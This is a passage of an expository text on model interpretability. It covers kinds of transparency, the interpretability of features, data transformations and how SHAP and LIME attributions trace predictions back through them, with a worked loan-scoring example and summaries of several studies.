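*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Suppose the lender's program rounds incomes down to the nearest thousand when it reads them. A 31-year-old who earns 35,900 should score 0.035 and get the loan, but the program uses 35 instead of 35.9, calculates a score of −0.01 and rejects the application. Nobody could find this mistake by reading the published formula. Similar errors survive even in widely used scientific software. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two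 standard packages and discovered coding errors only because the results disagreed.

Creel thinks structural transparency captures the best of simulatability and decomposability. People need to know how the components work together. Being able to follow one path isn't enough, since that path might lead straight to an error message.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the computer's memory. The same error could affect a loan decision. A computer can store an income of 40 as the binary number 101000. If the first 1 flips to 0, the number becomes 8, and the 30-year-old's score falls from 0.2 to −1.4. Because the formula and the code are both correct, an auditor who repeats the calculation will approve the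 loan and will not know why the computer refused it. Only a record of the values the program used on that occasion would explain the refusal.

Training a network is also a run of a program. Repeating it exactly requires the code, the data, the random starting parameters and the order in which the program read the examples.

Creel's example for data is a risk score that counts a defendant's previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the score reflects that bias. Finding it requires knowing how the data were produced, because neither the algorithm nor the code shows it. Run transparency is therefore a rather broad category, covering both a flipped bit that affects one applicant once and skewed arrest records that affect everyone the model scores. A person could miss either cause of a prediction even if the model passed all of Lipton's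 tests.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. The truncated income and the flipped bit are two examples. Conversely, an engineer might have complete logs of one decision by a deep network and still be unable to say what rule the network follows.

### Passing one test and failing the others

Not everyone thinks that Lipton's criteria are independent. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange them as nested levels. In their scheme, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. If that were right, an auditor who had worked through a model by hand could skip the other two tests. Counterexamples are easy to find:

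| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | yes | yes | yes |
| Network with three internal variables | yes | no | no |
| Hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms | no | yes | no |
| Logistic regression with a penalty, on 10,000 anonymous features | no | no | yes |

A person can work through the small network in under a minute, but its internal variables needn't mean anything and its loss isn't convex.

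The second model in Caruana and colleagues' paper is a GAM with pair terms that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each term is a graph of one feature, such as the number of recent hospital stays, or a heat map of two. Reading a value from each of the 4,456 terms and adding them up would take about five hours, at 2 seconds for each reading and each addition. Caruana and colleagues still call the model intelligible, because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient and software can sort them by size. Sorting helps a doctor with a single patient, but the full calculation is still long. The training software builds the curves step by step from many small trees and ranks the pairs to choose which to include, with no proof that the result is unique.

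The last model in the table has exactly one solution, and training is certain to find it. But a person would need about 11 hours to calculate a prediction and would not know what any of the features were.

Part of the disagreement is over what "algorithmic transparency" means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output, although their example, the loss surface of a linear model, concerns training. Billa and colleagues also define it by the path from input to output, and apply it to models such as k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar stored examples and has almost no training procedure. By that definition, a model that a person can work through is probably algorithmically transparent. But the other step in the nesting fails on any definition, since people ran Slack and colleagues' trees correctly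 when the inputs were only letters.

Being able to read a model's parts doesn't mean its training is understood. According to *BAM*, neural additive models use a separate small network to learn the curve for each feature, while a variant, GP-NAM, learns its curves with a convex loss. Both produce the same kind of graph, but only GP-NAM's loss guarantees that any local minimum found in training is also a global one.

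Lipton thinks that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means giving up either algorithmic transparency or decomposability. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs mean something. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well. Its weights then apply to quantities that few people could explain, although mathematicians can prove things about the solution its training finds.

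## Original and transformed input data

Here is another loan model, no longer than the first:

score = 1.1 + 0.99 × x₁ − 0.42 × x₂

The loan model can be rewritten so that its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are combinations of age and income. Apart from rounding, it gives everyone the same score as the original model. An applicant with x₁ = −1.06 and x₂ = −0.35, for example, scores 0.2 and gets the loan. Anyone who could work through the original model can work through this one, and its training can have the same guarantees. But a refused applicant who reads the formula can't tell what to change, and an auditor can't tell whether the lender favours older people.

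A formula is informative only to someone who knows what its inputs are. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) concludes from several applied projects that models are "only as interpretable as their features". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German handbook for developers and auditors, sets the same condition for linear models. It also asks developers to document every pre-processing step and to check whether users need the pre-processing explained.

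*Original data* are the data as someone recorded them, such as an age of 30 and an income of 40. A *transformation* is any step that changes the original data before the model receives them. The transformations and the model together form a *pipeline*.

### Seven properties a feature can have

Zytek and colleagues think "interpretable" is too vague a word to describe features and split it into several properties. Their running example is an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

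A feature is *readable* if its users know the words or codes it uses, such as "horsepower" rather than "x12". It is *human-worded* if it also puts things the way users naturally would, such as "colour: blue" rather than "colour is blue: true". It is *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity that people can reason about, such as horsepower. Few people can reason about a normalized horsepower of −0.8.

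A *meaningful* feature is one that users have reason to connect with the prediction. Horsepower is meaningful for predicting a car's top speed because it plausibly affects speed. If the fast cars in the data happened to be red, colour would help the model predict top speed, but it wouldn't be meaningful because users would have no reason to connect it with speed. An *abstract concept* is a quantity that experts calculate from several others and express in the users' own language, such as a car's "quality".

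| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Normalized horsepower | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Colour is blue" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| x12 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Quality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two more properties concern the link between a feature and its raw data. A feature is *trackable* if someone can find the raw data it came from, and *simulatable* if someone knows enough to recompute it from that data. (Lipton applies simulatability to a whole model rather than to one input.) Given a daily record of a car's mileage, "total miles travelled per year" has both properties. "Yearly miles travelled" is only trackable, because it might be a total, an average or a trend.

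Zytek and colleagues classify "quality" as neither trackable nor simulatable, although it is the only feature that passes every test in the table. A buyer knows what high quality means but cannot check the number given for it.

### Where users got stuck

Researchers had rarely defined what makes a feature interpretable. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features in machine learning, and found 106. Of these, 49 claimed to produce such features, but only 18 of the 49 defined them concretely. Of all 106 papers, 30 offered a definition or a measure, however brief. Seven of those 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or engineered it, or if it resembled features that people had selected or engineered. Only one paper measured interpretability with users, by giving 35 people the formula for each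 feature and asking them to calculate its value on new data. Two papers preferred unreadable features where privacy matters.

Features that people made by hand and described in plain English can still confuse users. Social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse decide which ones to investigate, and some of them see a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a linear regression with over 400 hand-made features. Zytek and colleagues found that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Some features were awkwardly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but puzzling. For example, the model lowered the predicted risk when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert couldn't imagine why that would protect a child.

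*Sibyl* (2021), which reports on this work with screeners in Larimer County, found one promising aid, a display of how much each factor contributed to the score. It did not determine whether the display affects decisions.

In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. The model's features are aggregates, such as the standard deviation and slope of a patient's heart rate over some period, rather than the full heart-rate curve. The clinicians found these aggregates unfamiliar, and all six wanted to see the original records behind a feature. One estimated that looking them up by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues therefore built their tool so that users can trace each feature back to its records.

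Security analysts also preferred the raw data. Some malware generates a long list of internet addresses and tries them until it reaches one that its operator, who runs the same generator, has registered. A model can flag an infected computer from features such as the number of failed lookups or how random the addresses look, but the analysts needed the addresses themselves, from the server logs, to decide whether the alarm was real.

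All three cases come from the researchers' own projects. They are good evidence of what experts ask for, but weaker evidence that better features lead to better decisions.

### What transformations lose

Developers have good reasons to transform data. A linear regression can't multiply a weight by the word "blue", many models can't handle a missing value, and some predict better when their inputs have similar scales. How much harder a transformation makes the model to understand depends partly on whether anyone can get the original value back.

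| Transformation | Can someone undo it? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | exactly, with the mean and deviation | the units |
| Logarithm | exactly, for positive numbers | a fixed effect per unit |
| One-hot encoding | exactly, if every category has a column | natural wording |
| All principal components | exactly, with the weights that define them | a name for each input |
| Some principal components | in part, as an approximation | whatever the dropped components held |
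| Binning | in part, as a range | differences within a bin |
| Learned embedding | usually in part | named quantities and some detail |
| Averaging over time | no | the individual readings and their order |
| Imputation without a flag | no | whether anyone measured the value |

To *standardize* a feature, the usual form of scaling, a program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Say the lender's applicants have a mean age of 40 with a deviation of 10, and a mean income of 50 with a deviation of 20. The original loan model becomes

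score = 1.1 + 0.4 × (standardized age) + 1.0 × (standardized income)

The 30-year-old with an income of 40 now has the inputs −1 and −0.5, and the score is still 1.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2. A reader needs the means and deviations to turn these inputs back into years and thousands, and can't interpret an income of −0.5 without them. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a house-price model whose default explanation lists the median income of a block as 1.23. The paper's software displays it as $34,231.

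Scaling also raises the weight of income from 1.25 to 2.5 times the weight of age. The original weights arbitrarily compare one year of age with one thousand of income. The new ones compare a typical difference in age with a typical difference in income, so the transformed model is arguably more informative here. But what counts as typical depends on the applicants. If their incomes had a standard deviation of only 5, income's standardized weight would be 0.25, although nobody's score would change. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that weights can be fragile with respect to pre-processing, and this is a mild case because the predictions stay the same.

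A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences. If the lender used the logarithm of income, a rise from 20 to 40 would add as much to the score as a rise from 100 to 200. An economist may find that natural, but many loan officers wouldn't. The transformation also fails for an applicant with no income, since zero has no logarithm, so programs often add 1 to the income first.

*One-hot encoding* replaces a category with a yes-or-no column for each option. For example, "colour: blue" becomes "colour is blue: true", "colour is red: false" and so on. This loses no information unless the program merges rare categories into "other". The child welfare screeners still disliked the result, preferring "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: false".

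### The loan model in principal components

*Principal component analysis* replaces features with weighted sums of them. The first component is the sum that varies most across the data, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Developers use it to reduce hundreds of related features to a few.

If the lender's older applicants tend to earn more, the components of standardized age and income are

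x₁ = (age + income) / √2

x₂ = (age − income) / √2

In these terms, the weight of x₁ is (0.4 + 1.0) / √2 = 0.99 and the weight of x₂ is (0.4 − 1.0) / √2 = −0.42, which gives the loan model with unreadable inputs. The transformation is exactly reversible, since (x₁ + x₂) / √2 gives back the standardized age. A patient reader can still describe the components in words, because x₁ is high for people who are both old and well paid, and x₂ is high for people who are old for their income. With 50 features, each component would be a sum of 50 terms, and few people could say what it represented, although a program could still reverse the transformation exactly.

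Developers usually keep only the first few components. If the lender drops x₂, the model becomes 1.1 + 0.99 × x₁, or

score = 1.1 + 0.7 × (standardized age) + 0.7 × (standardized income)

Age and income now appear to matter equally, although income previously had two and a half times the weight of age. This equality comes from the definition of x₁, not from data on who repaid their loans. If the lender refitted the remaining weight, the numbers for age and income would change together.

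Some decisions change as well. The 30-year-old's score falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which is still just enough to qualify. A 20-year-old who earns 60 has the same x₁, so their score also falls to 0.05, from 0.8. Applicants with no income now qualify from age 50 instead of 75.

### Values that nobody can recover

*Binning* replaces a number with a range. If the lender grouped ages by decade, the model could no longer distinguish a 30-year-old applicant from a 39-year-old with the same income, whose scores differ by 0.36 when the model uses exact ages. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the features in FICO's credit models include binned values for the debt ratio and the average age of accounts.

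How much a reader minds having numbers grouped into bins depends on where the boundaries are. Child welfare screeners often relied on age groups that follow a child's development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. A program that divides forest elevations into bins of equal width produces ranges like 2,525 to 3,192 metres, whereas an ecologist would think of foothills and alpine zones.

Averaging input data over time discards how much the values vary and the order they came in. Heart rates of 80, 80, 80, 80 and of 60, 100, 60, 100 have the same mean. The standard deviation distinguishes them, but not 60, 100, 60, 100 from 60, 60, 100, 100, and a doctor might treat a heart rate that jumps once very differently from one that keeps jumping.

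*Imputation* fills in missing values, often with the mean. A 30-year-old who left the income field blank would get an income of 50 and a score of 0.7, better than the 0.2 they would get for truthfully entering 40. Unless the pipeline adds a flag, nobody looking at the inputs later can tell that 50 from a real one. In another of Zytek and colleagues' projects, filled-in readings confused engineers who were looking for faults in satellite signals, and the engineers asked to see which readings were real.

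A *learned embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network computes from a text or an image so that similar items get similar lists. Nobody chose what each number should stand for, but much of the original may still be recoverable from the list. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes how Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted random pixels until they produced the same internal variables as a given image. They recovered that image with high fidelity from the sixth level of a network. Recovering the image doesn't explain what any single number stands for.

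So a transformation can be reversible without being understandable. It is also common for an understandable transformation to be irreversible. "Teenager" doesn't show a child's exact age, and a total count of referrals doesn't show how many were for physical, sexual or emotional abuse, but a screener understands both immediately.

Keeping the original record next to the transformed value avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to reverse the transformation. A clinician who sees an average heart rate of 80 beside the heart rate curve still has all the detail in the original record. Linking an attribution to the original record in the same way is harder.

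### When the original data are less transparent

The clinicians and the security analysts both wanted original data, which suggests that the less the data has been transformed, the more transparent the model is. Images are a problem for this rule. People understand a picture at a glance, and Poretschkin and colleagues count image data as understandable if the thing to detect is clearly visible. But the model's inputs are separate pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a linear model on pixels is not decomposable. Its weights can still make sense together. For example, the weights that detect a handwritten 0 form a rough ring with a blank centre when arranged as a picture.

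Hand-made features have meanings, but a model that uses them may be less accurate. For example, a decision tree can sort small images of handwritten digits using five hand-made features (average brightness, amount of outline, number of corners, width and height). Its first test is whether the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, which makes sense because such a narrow digit is probably a 1. But at depth 3 the tree gets only about 33% of its training images right. To reach 50%, it needs a depth of about 10, so a reader may have to follow ten tests to see how it sorted one image. A tree that uses the raw pixels gets about 50% at depth 3, but it isn't clear why it tests those particular pixels.

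Five crude features are a weak test of what hand-made features can do, and a study of DNA found the opposite result, with hand-made features giving higher accuracy than raw input. The task was to predict where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. Huynh and colleagues report that a decision tree testing raw positions in the sequence was 75.0% accurate, while one testing features such as the share of Gs in a stretch was 86.9% accurate. A transformer, a large opaque network, reached 87.6%.

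Unlike pixels, the lines of a server log are clear individually but hard to understand together, because a log can run to millions of them. The difficulty in the malware project was selecting the few lines that explained an alarm. The number of failed lookups helps an analyst find the suspicious computer, and the log entries let the analyst confirm the suspicion. Poretschkin and colleagues don't consider raw, high-dimensional sensor data understandable, because people can't link it to particular states without substantial effort.

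Concepts made by experts are even further from the raw data, and can be easier to use. In online education, Zytek and colleagues found that the most useful features were often concepts such as "participation", which experts calculate from hours of video watched and homework attempts. Someone has to decide how much an hour of video counts towards the score. A student who watches every video and one who attempts every exercise could get the same score, and a teacher would probably want to tell them apart. Publishing the formula makes the concept simulatable without making it less readable.

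What counts as "original" data depends partly on where the records begin. A program computes the heart rate on a hospital monitor by counting beats in an electrical signal, yet no clinician in the surgery project asked for the voltage. Showing the original data works best when someone needs to check whether an input is true, but a well-chosen transformation is often better for seeing a pattern across many cases.

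### Building readable features during training

A simple model can't use text directly, so developers have to choose between embeddings, which are opaque, and handmade features, which take a lot of work to produce. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to propose readable features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has the language model compare items in pairs and describe what distinguishes them. On online debates, the resulting features were about as accurate as established methods at predicting which arguments persuaded people.

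*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a language model to write input features and revise them repeatedly during training. The language model writes ten yes-or-no questions and answers them for every example, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each answer. The language model then writes replacement questions based on which examples the regression got wrong and which questions were useless. On credit-risk data, the final questions gave an accuracy of 69.0%. When the same language model classified the applicants directly, it scored 50.7%, little better than guessing, because it labelled most of them risky. The repetition may have added little, since the first set of questions already scored 65.3% and each of the three test sets had only about 100 cases.

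The result is only partly auditable, although Butler and colleagues describe it as fully auditable. Some of the credit questions are simple thresholds that anyone can check, such as whether an applicant has at least one seriously overdue account. But one of the questions for classifying emotions is about the "presence of concrete threat or aggressive action framing". A person can read the question and its weight but can't recompute the answer, which comes from a language model, so the opaque part of the pipeline has moved from the classifier to the inputs. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, the feature is readable but not simulatable.

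Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, avoid this by using the language model only in training. In each round, the language model receives up to 100 examples, weighted towards those that the existing rules explain badly, and writes one new rule as a short piece of code. A program scores the rule on all the training data and keeps or rejects it. Predictions then need only the code. The typical model had about 5 to 14 rules.

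Readable names also helped the language model write good rules. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the datasets, features, classes and categories with meaningless identifiers, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Several of the datasets are famous, and the language model may have recognised them by name, which could explain part of the difference.

These systems still give up some accuracy by using only readable inputs. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) combined readable features from a language model with embeddings and word counts on three datasets, and all three types of input together performed better than any smaller combination.

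Huynh and colleagues measured how much accuracy their DNA trees lose when features must be readable. Their instructions to the language model require features to be simple, intuitive to a biologist and relevant to the task. Removing these requirements raised accuracy on new sequences from 76.2% to 81.0% for a tree with a single test, from 82.3% to 85.5% at depth 2, and from 85.6% to 86.7% at depth 3. The readable tree of depth 3 did as well as the unrestricted tree of depth 2, so on this task a tree with readable features needed about one extra test per prediction to reach the same accuracy.

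## Tracing a prediction back through data transformations

Suppose the 30-year-old with an income of 40 asks why they scored only 0.2 when the average applicant, aged 40 with an income of 50, scores 1.1. A lender using the original loan model can answer that their age lowered their score by 0.4 points (0.04 for each of ten years) and their income lowered it by 0.5. A lender using the principal-component version would instead answer that x₁ lowered the score by 1.05 points and x₂ raised it by 0.15. Both answers account for the whole difference of 0.9, but only the first is in terms of what the applicant wrote on the form.

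A formula for the pipeline keeps the two answers apart:

f(x) = g(T(x))

Here x is the original data, T stands for the transformations, and g is the model that receives their output. An explanation of g divides the score between x₁ and x₂, while an explanation of f divides it between age and income. To trace a prediction back to the original data, a person needs an explanation of f or a way to convert an explanation of g into one.

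### Shapley values

An *attribution* is a number, such as the −0.4 for age, for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. The most common way to calculate attributions comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players, and the same formula can divide a prediction among features. Let v(S) be the score to expect for an applicant when someone knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

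φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the set of all features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Imagine someone learning the features one at a time. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected score when the person learns i.

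The loan model uses only age and income, so there are two possible orders in which to reveal them. The expected score is 1.1 when nothing is known about the applicant, 0.7 given only the age of 30, 0.6 given only the income of 40, and 0.2 given both. Learning the age lowers the expected score by 0.4 whether it comes first (from 1.1 to 0.7) or second (from 0.6 to 0.2), so the Shapley value of age is −0.4.

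When features interact, the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they are revealed. The lender gives one extra point to applicants who both own a home and have a permanent job. Suppose half of all applicants own a home and half, independently, have a permanent job. The expected bonus is 0.25 before either feature is known, 0.5 after learning that an applicant owns a home, and 1 after learning that they also have a permanent job. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds 0.5, so each has a Shapley value of 0.375, the average of the two.

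Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that for a given value function v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The proof does not settle what v should be. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an explainer has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can change the attributions.

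### KernelSHAP and LIME

The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, needs only the model's outputs. It keeps the applicant's features in S and fills in the others from a *background row*, the record of another person. It runs the model on this mixture, repeats this with other background rows, and averages the outputs to get v(S).

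After repeating this for many sets S, KernelSHAP fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features the set contains. The coefficients are the attributions. In this fit, a set with s of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 12 features, a set of one has a weight of 0.083 and a set of six has a weight of only 0.0003. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. If the program covers every set, these weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values for the chosen background rows.

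LIME also fits a linear model to outputs, but it concentrates on cases similar to the one it explains. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME deletes random words, runs the classifier on each altered text, and gives each result the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It then selects a limited number of words and fits a coefficient for each. For data in tables, LIME alters the numbers instead.

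KernelSHAP and LIME measure different things even on the loan model. If LIME reports slopes per standard deviation, it gives 0.4 for age and 1.0 for income for every applicant. KernelSHAP gives −0.4 and −0.5 for this applicant, and zero for both features for an average applicant. The two methods give age the same magnitude only because this applicant is exactly one standard deviation younger than average.

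### From transformed inputs to original columns

The most direct way to explain f is to give the explainer the whole pipeline. The explainer changes the age or income, the pipeline recomputes the components, and the attributions are −0.4 and −0.5 however the lender has transformed the data. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work this way, so it can delete words from a text even when the classifier receives embeddings. The original units still have to suit the question. For example, LIME explains images by hiding patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of patches could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro.

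*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses a pipeline that turns 12 columns of census data into 106 by one-hot encoding, but gives the explainers only the original 12. An explainer given all 106 would produce 15 separate attributions for a person's occupation. LIME would also test the model on people with two occupations or none.

Another approach is to explain g and add up the attributions for the features derived from each original column. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) does this for race, and uses a model that predicts lung cancer to show why the separate attributions can mislead. A non-smoker may have a low predicted risk both because "smoker: no" is 1 and because "smoker: yes" is 0, which makes one fact look like two. The sum equals the attribution for the whole column if the model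 only adds up its terms, but the two can differ if the terms interact, because an explainer that handles the features separately includes impossible people in its averages, such as someone who is both a smoker and a non-smoker.

Principal components are harder, because each one mixes several columns. For the loan model, someone can split each component's attribution according to how much age and income added to that component for this applicant:

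| | Through x₁ | Through x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.70 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Income | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| Both | −1.05 | +0.15 | −0.90 |

This gives the right answer only because the model is linear. A cruder rule divides each component's attribution in proportion to the size of the weights that define the component. Age and income have weights of equal size in both components, so each would get half of −1.05 and half of 0.15, for a total of −0.45. In a neural network, the attributions for the components generally don't determine those for the original features, because they don't show how the network would respond to other mixtures.

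Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, also warn that projecting attributions back from components gives only an approximation. They recommend moving the transformation into the network by setting the first layer's weights to those of the principal components. The other layers are trained while the first stays fixed, and then all the layers are trained together. SHAP or LIME can then attribute predictions directly to the original inputs. As long as the first layer stays fixed, though, the network computes the same function as a pipeline that calculates the components separately and passes them to a network. The two differ only in whether the transformation counts as part of the model, and an auditor could get the same explanation by applying the explainer to the whole original pipeline.

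A developer can also avoid the problem by never mixing columns. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system in which every processed column comes from exactly one original column. For each case, a pretrained neural network finds up to 400 similar training examples. The system fits a linear correction to them, adds it to a linear model of the whole dataset, and predicts from the combined coefficients. It then lists each contribution under the name of the original column. Over 386 tests, its accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points below that of the neural network it builds on.

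The contributions add up exactly to the linear score, but they don't cover the whole pipeline. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still affect the prediction, because changing it can change which examples the network selects and therefore all the other coefficients.

### How binning changes an attribution

The choice of transformation still affects an explanation that covers the whole pipeline. Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants are under 50, and the lender replaces every age under 50 with 36 and every other age with 56. The average age is still 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 56 = 40. The 30-year-old now counts as 36, so their age contributes 0.04 × (36 − 40) = −0.16 instead of −0.4. The model's parameters haven't changed, but age seems less important because the transformation replaces a fairly unusual age with a category that includes most applicants.

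But the score has changed from 0.2 to 0.44, which raises the estimated probability of repayment from 0.55 to 0.61. The applicant gets the loan either way and might never notice the change.

Hwang and colleagues studied this effect in US survey data from Virginia. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned over $50,000, based on eight features, and whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance, based on 16 features. They divided ages into ranges of equal width or groups of equal size, and merged racial categories in various ways, such as one group versus everyone else.

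For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then divided ages into 12 equal-width ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. With the same model and explainer, age's SHAP value fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place.

In other experiments, the researchers trained a new model for each encoding. Age then moved by as many as 20 places in the feature importance ranking for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. Encoding race as one group versus all others lowered the average SHAP value of race, whichever group they chose. A company could therefore choose an encoding to hide how much its model relies on age or race.

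### How much of the change is noise

KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so their attributions vary slightly between runs on the same model and data. Patel measured this variation and used it as a *noise floor*, the change to expect from rerunning the same explainer. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from 1994 US census records who earned over $50,000. Without retraining the forest, Patel then replaced ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 ranges that had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

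| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings in which age's attribution moved more than the noise floor | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical movement, as a multiple of the noise floor | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest median correlation between old and new feature rankings | 0.979 | 0.986 |

The change in LIME's attributions exceeded the noise floor only with three ranges. With finer ranges, a user who ran LIME once on each version could not tell the effect of binning from noise. Finer ranges may still have affected LIME, because Patel used the same random samples before and after binning, whereas the noise floor compares different samples. KernelSHAP may respond more strongly partly because its definition requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Any change in the prediction therefore has to appear in them, while LIME's linear model can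 absorb the change in its constant term.

Depending on the encoding, the binning changed the predicted class of one to seven of the 120 people, and the forest's performance on new data hardly fell. Yet 45% to 94% of people kept the same class while their SHAP attribution for age moved further than in 95% of the reruns. A developer who checks only that a new encoding preserves accuracy could easily miss this shift in attributions. Patel tested one feature in one dataset, so the exact figures may not apply to other features or datasets.

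### Two correct explanations of different predictions

Patel proves that SHAP does not give contradictory explanations of one prediction in this kind of experiment, because the input to the fixed model has changed.

KernelSHAP tests the loan model on mixtures of two people. One mixture might combine the applicant's income of 40 with someone else's age of 52, which binning would turn into 56. Binning both people first and mixing them afterwards gives the same row. This holds for every mixture, because binning changes the age column and ignores the others. If q is the binning, x the applicant and b a background row, then

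q(splice(x, b, S)) = splice(q(x), q(b), S)

where "splice" takes the features in S from its first argument and the rest from its second. The model therefore receives identical rows in both cases, and for a set of background rows B,

KernelSHAP(g ∘ q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(g, q(x), q(B))

The left side is the explanation of a pipeline that bins the age and then applies the fixed model g. The right side is the explanation of g alone, for a person whose recorded age is the binned one. Patel also checked the equation on 12 people under two encodings and found no difference. In the loan example, −0.16 is exactly the original model's attribution for a 36-year-old among people aged 36 or 56. Both −0.4 and −0.16 are correct, but for different inputs.

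The equation fails for LIME, which alters ages on the original scale and fits a straight line to a score that jumps at 50. If few of the altered ages reach 50, the line will be almost flat.

The proof doesn't justify deciding with exact ages and explaining with binned ones, since the explanation then describes a pipeline the lender did not use. Anyone who knows the starting value could detect the mismatch by adding the attributions to it, because 1.1 − 0.16 − 0.5 is 0.44 and the actual score was 0.2. Hwang and colleagues used a weaker check, counting an explanation as faithful if its attributions led to the same class as the original prediction. The lender's explanation would pass because 0.2 and 0.44 both mean approval.

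### Why the two studies disagree about rankings

Hwang and colleagues report large changes in the importance of age, while Patel finds that rankings barely change. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Patel compares whole rankings, which stay similar when only one feature moves. Among 12 features, moving one by two places gives a rank correlation of 0.979, Patel's lowest median. Even the fall from first to fifth in Hwang and colleagues' example would leave a correlation of 0.93. In Patel's data, with three age ranges of equal width, age still moved by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP, although the top three features usually stayed the same.

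Hwang and colleagues retrained the model in the experiments that produced shifts of up to 20 places, so the model changed along with the data. Their income data have only eight original features, so a feature can move 20 places only if the ranking counts the one-hot columns separately. Patel instead ranks 12 original columns.

Some changes in ranking may also come from the explainer's sampling, which the 2025 study did not compare with the effect of encoding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP with new background rows in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. For a neural network trained on credit data, two runs on the same person disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. Condensing the background data into a few typical rows made the runs agree more, but the results often differed from those from the full data. Changing the background rows changes v, so an explanation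 is incomplete without a note of which rows the explainer used.

Strong evidence shows that binning changes the size of an attribution. Its effect on the order of the features varies from person to person, so it may change which features appear in an applicant's list of the top three reasons.

### Three meanings of "cause"

A person who asks what caused a prediction may want a record of which data the pipeline used. For the binned loan model, the record would show that the 30 came from the application form, a program replaced it with 36, and the formula used 36. Patel recommends recording the choice of transformation along with each explanation. A complete record also lists features that the pipeline read but that did not affect the score.

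The person may instead want to know how the output would change if an input changed. Changing the applicant's age from 30 to 45 has no effect on the binned model's output, but changing it to 50 adds 0.8 points. The records for all three ages differ only in their numbers, so the person can't answer this question from a record without the model. SHAP and LIME are attempts to summarise this kind of dependence.

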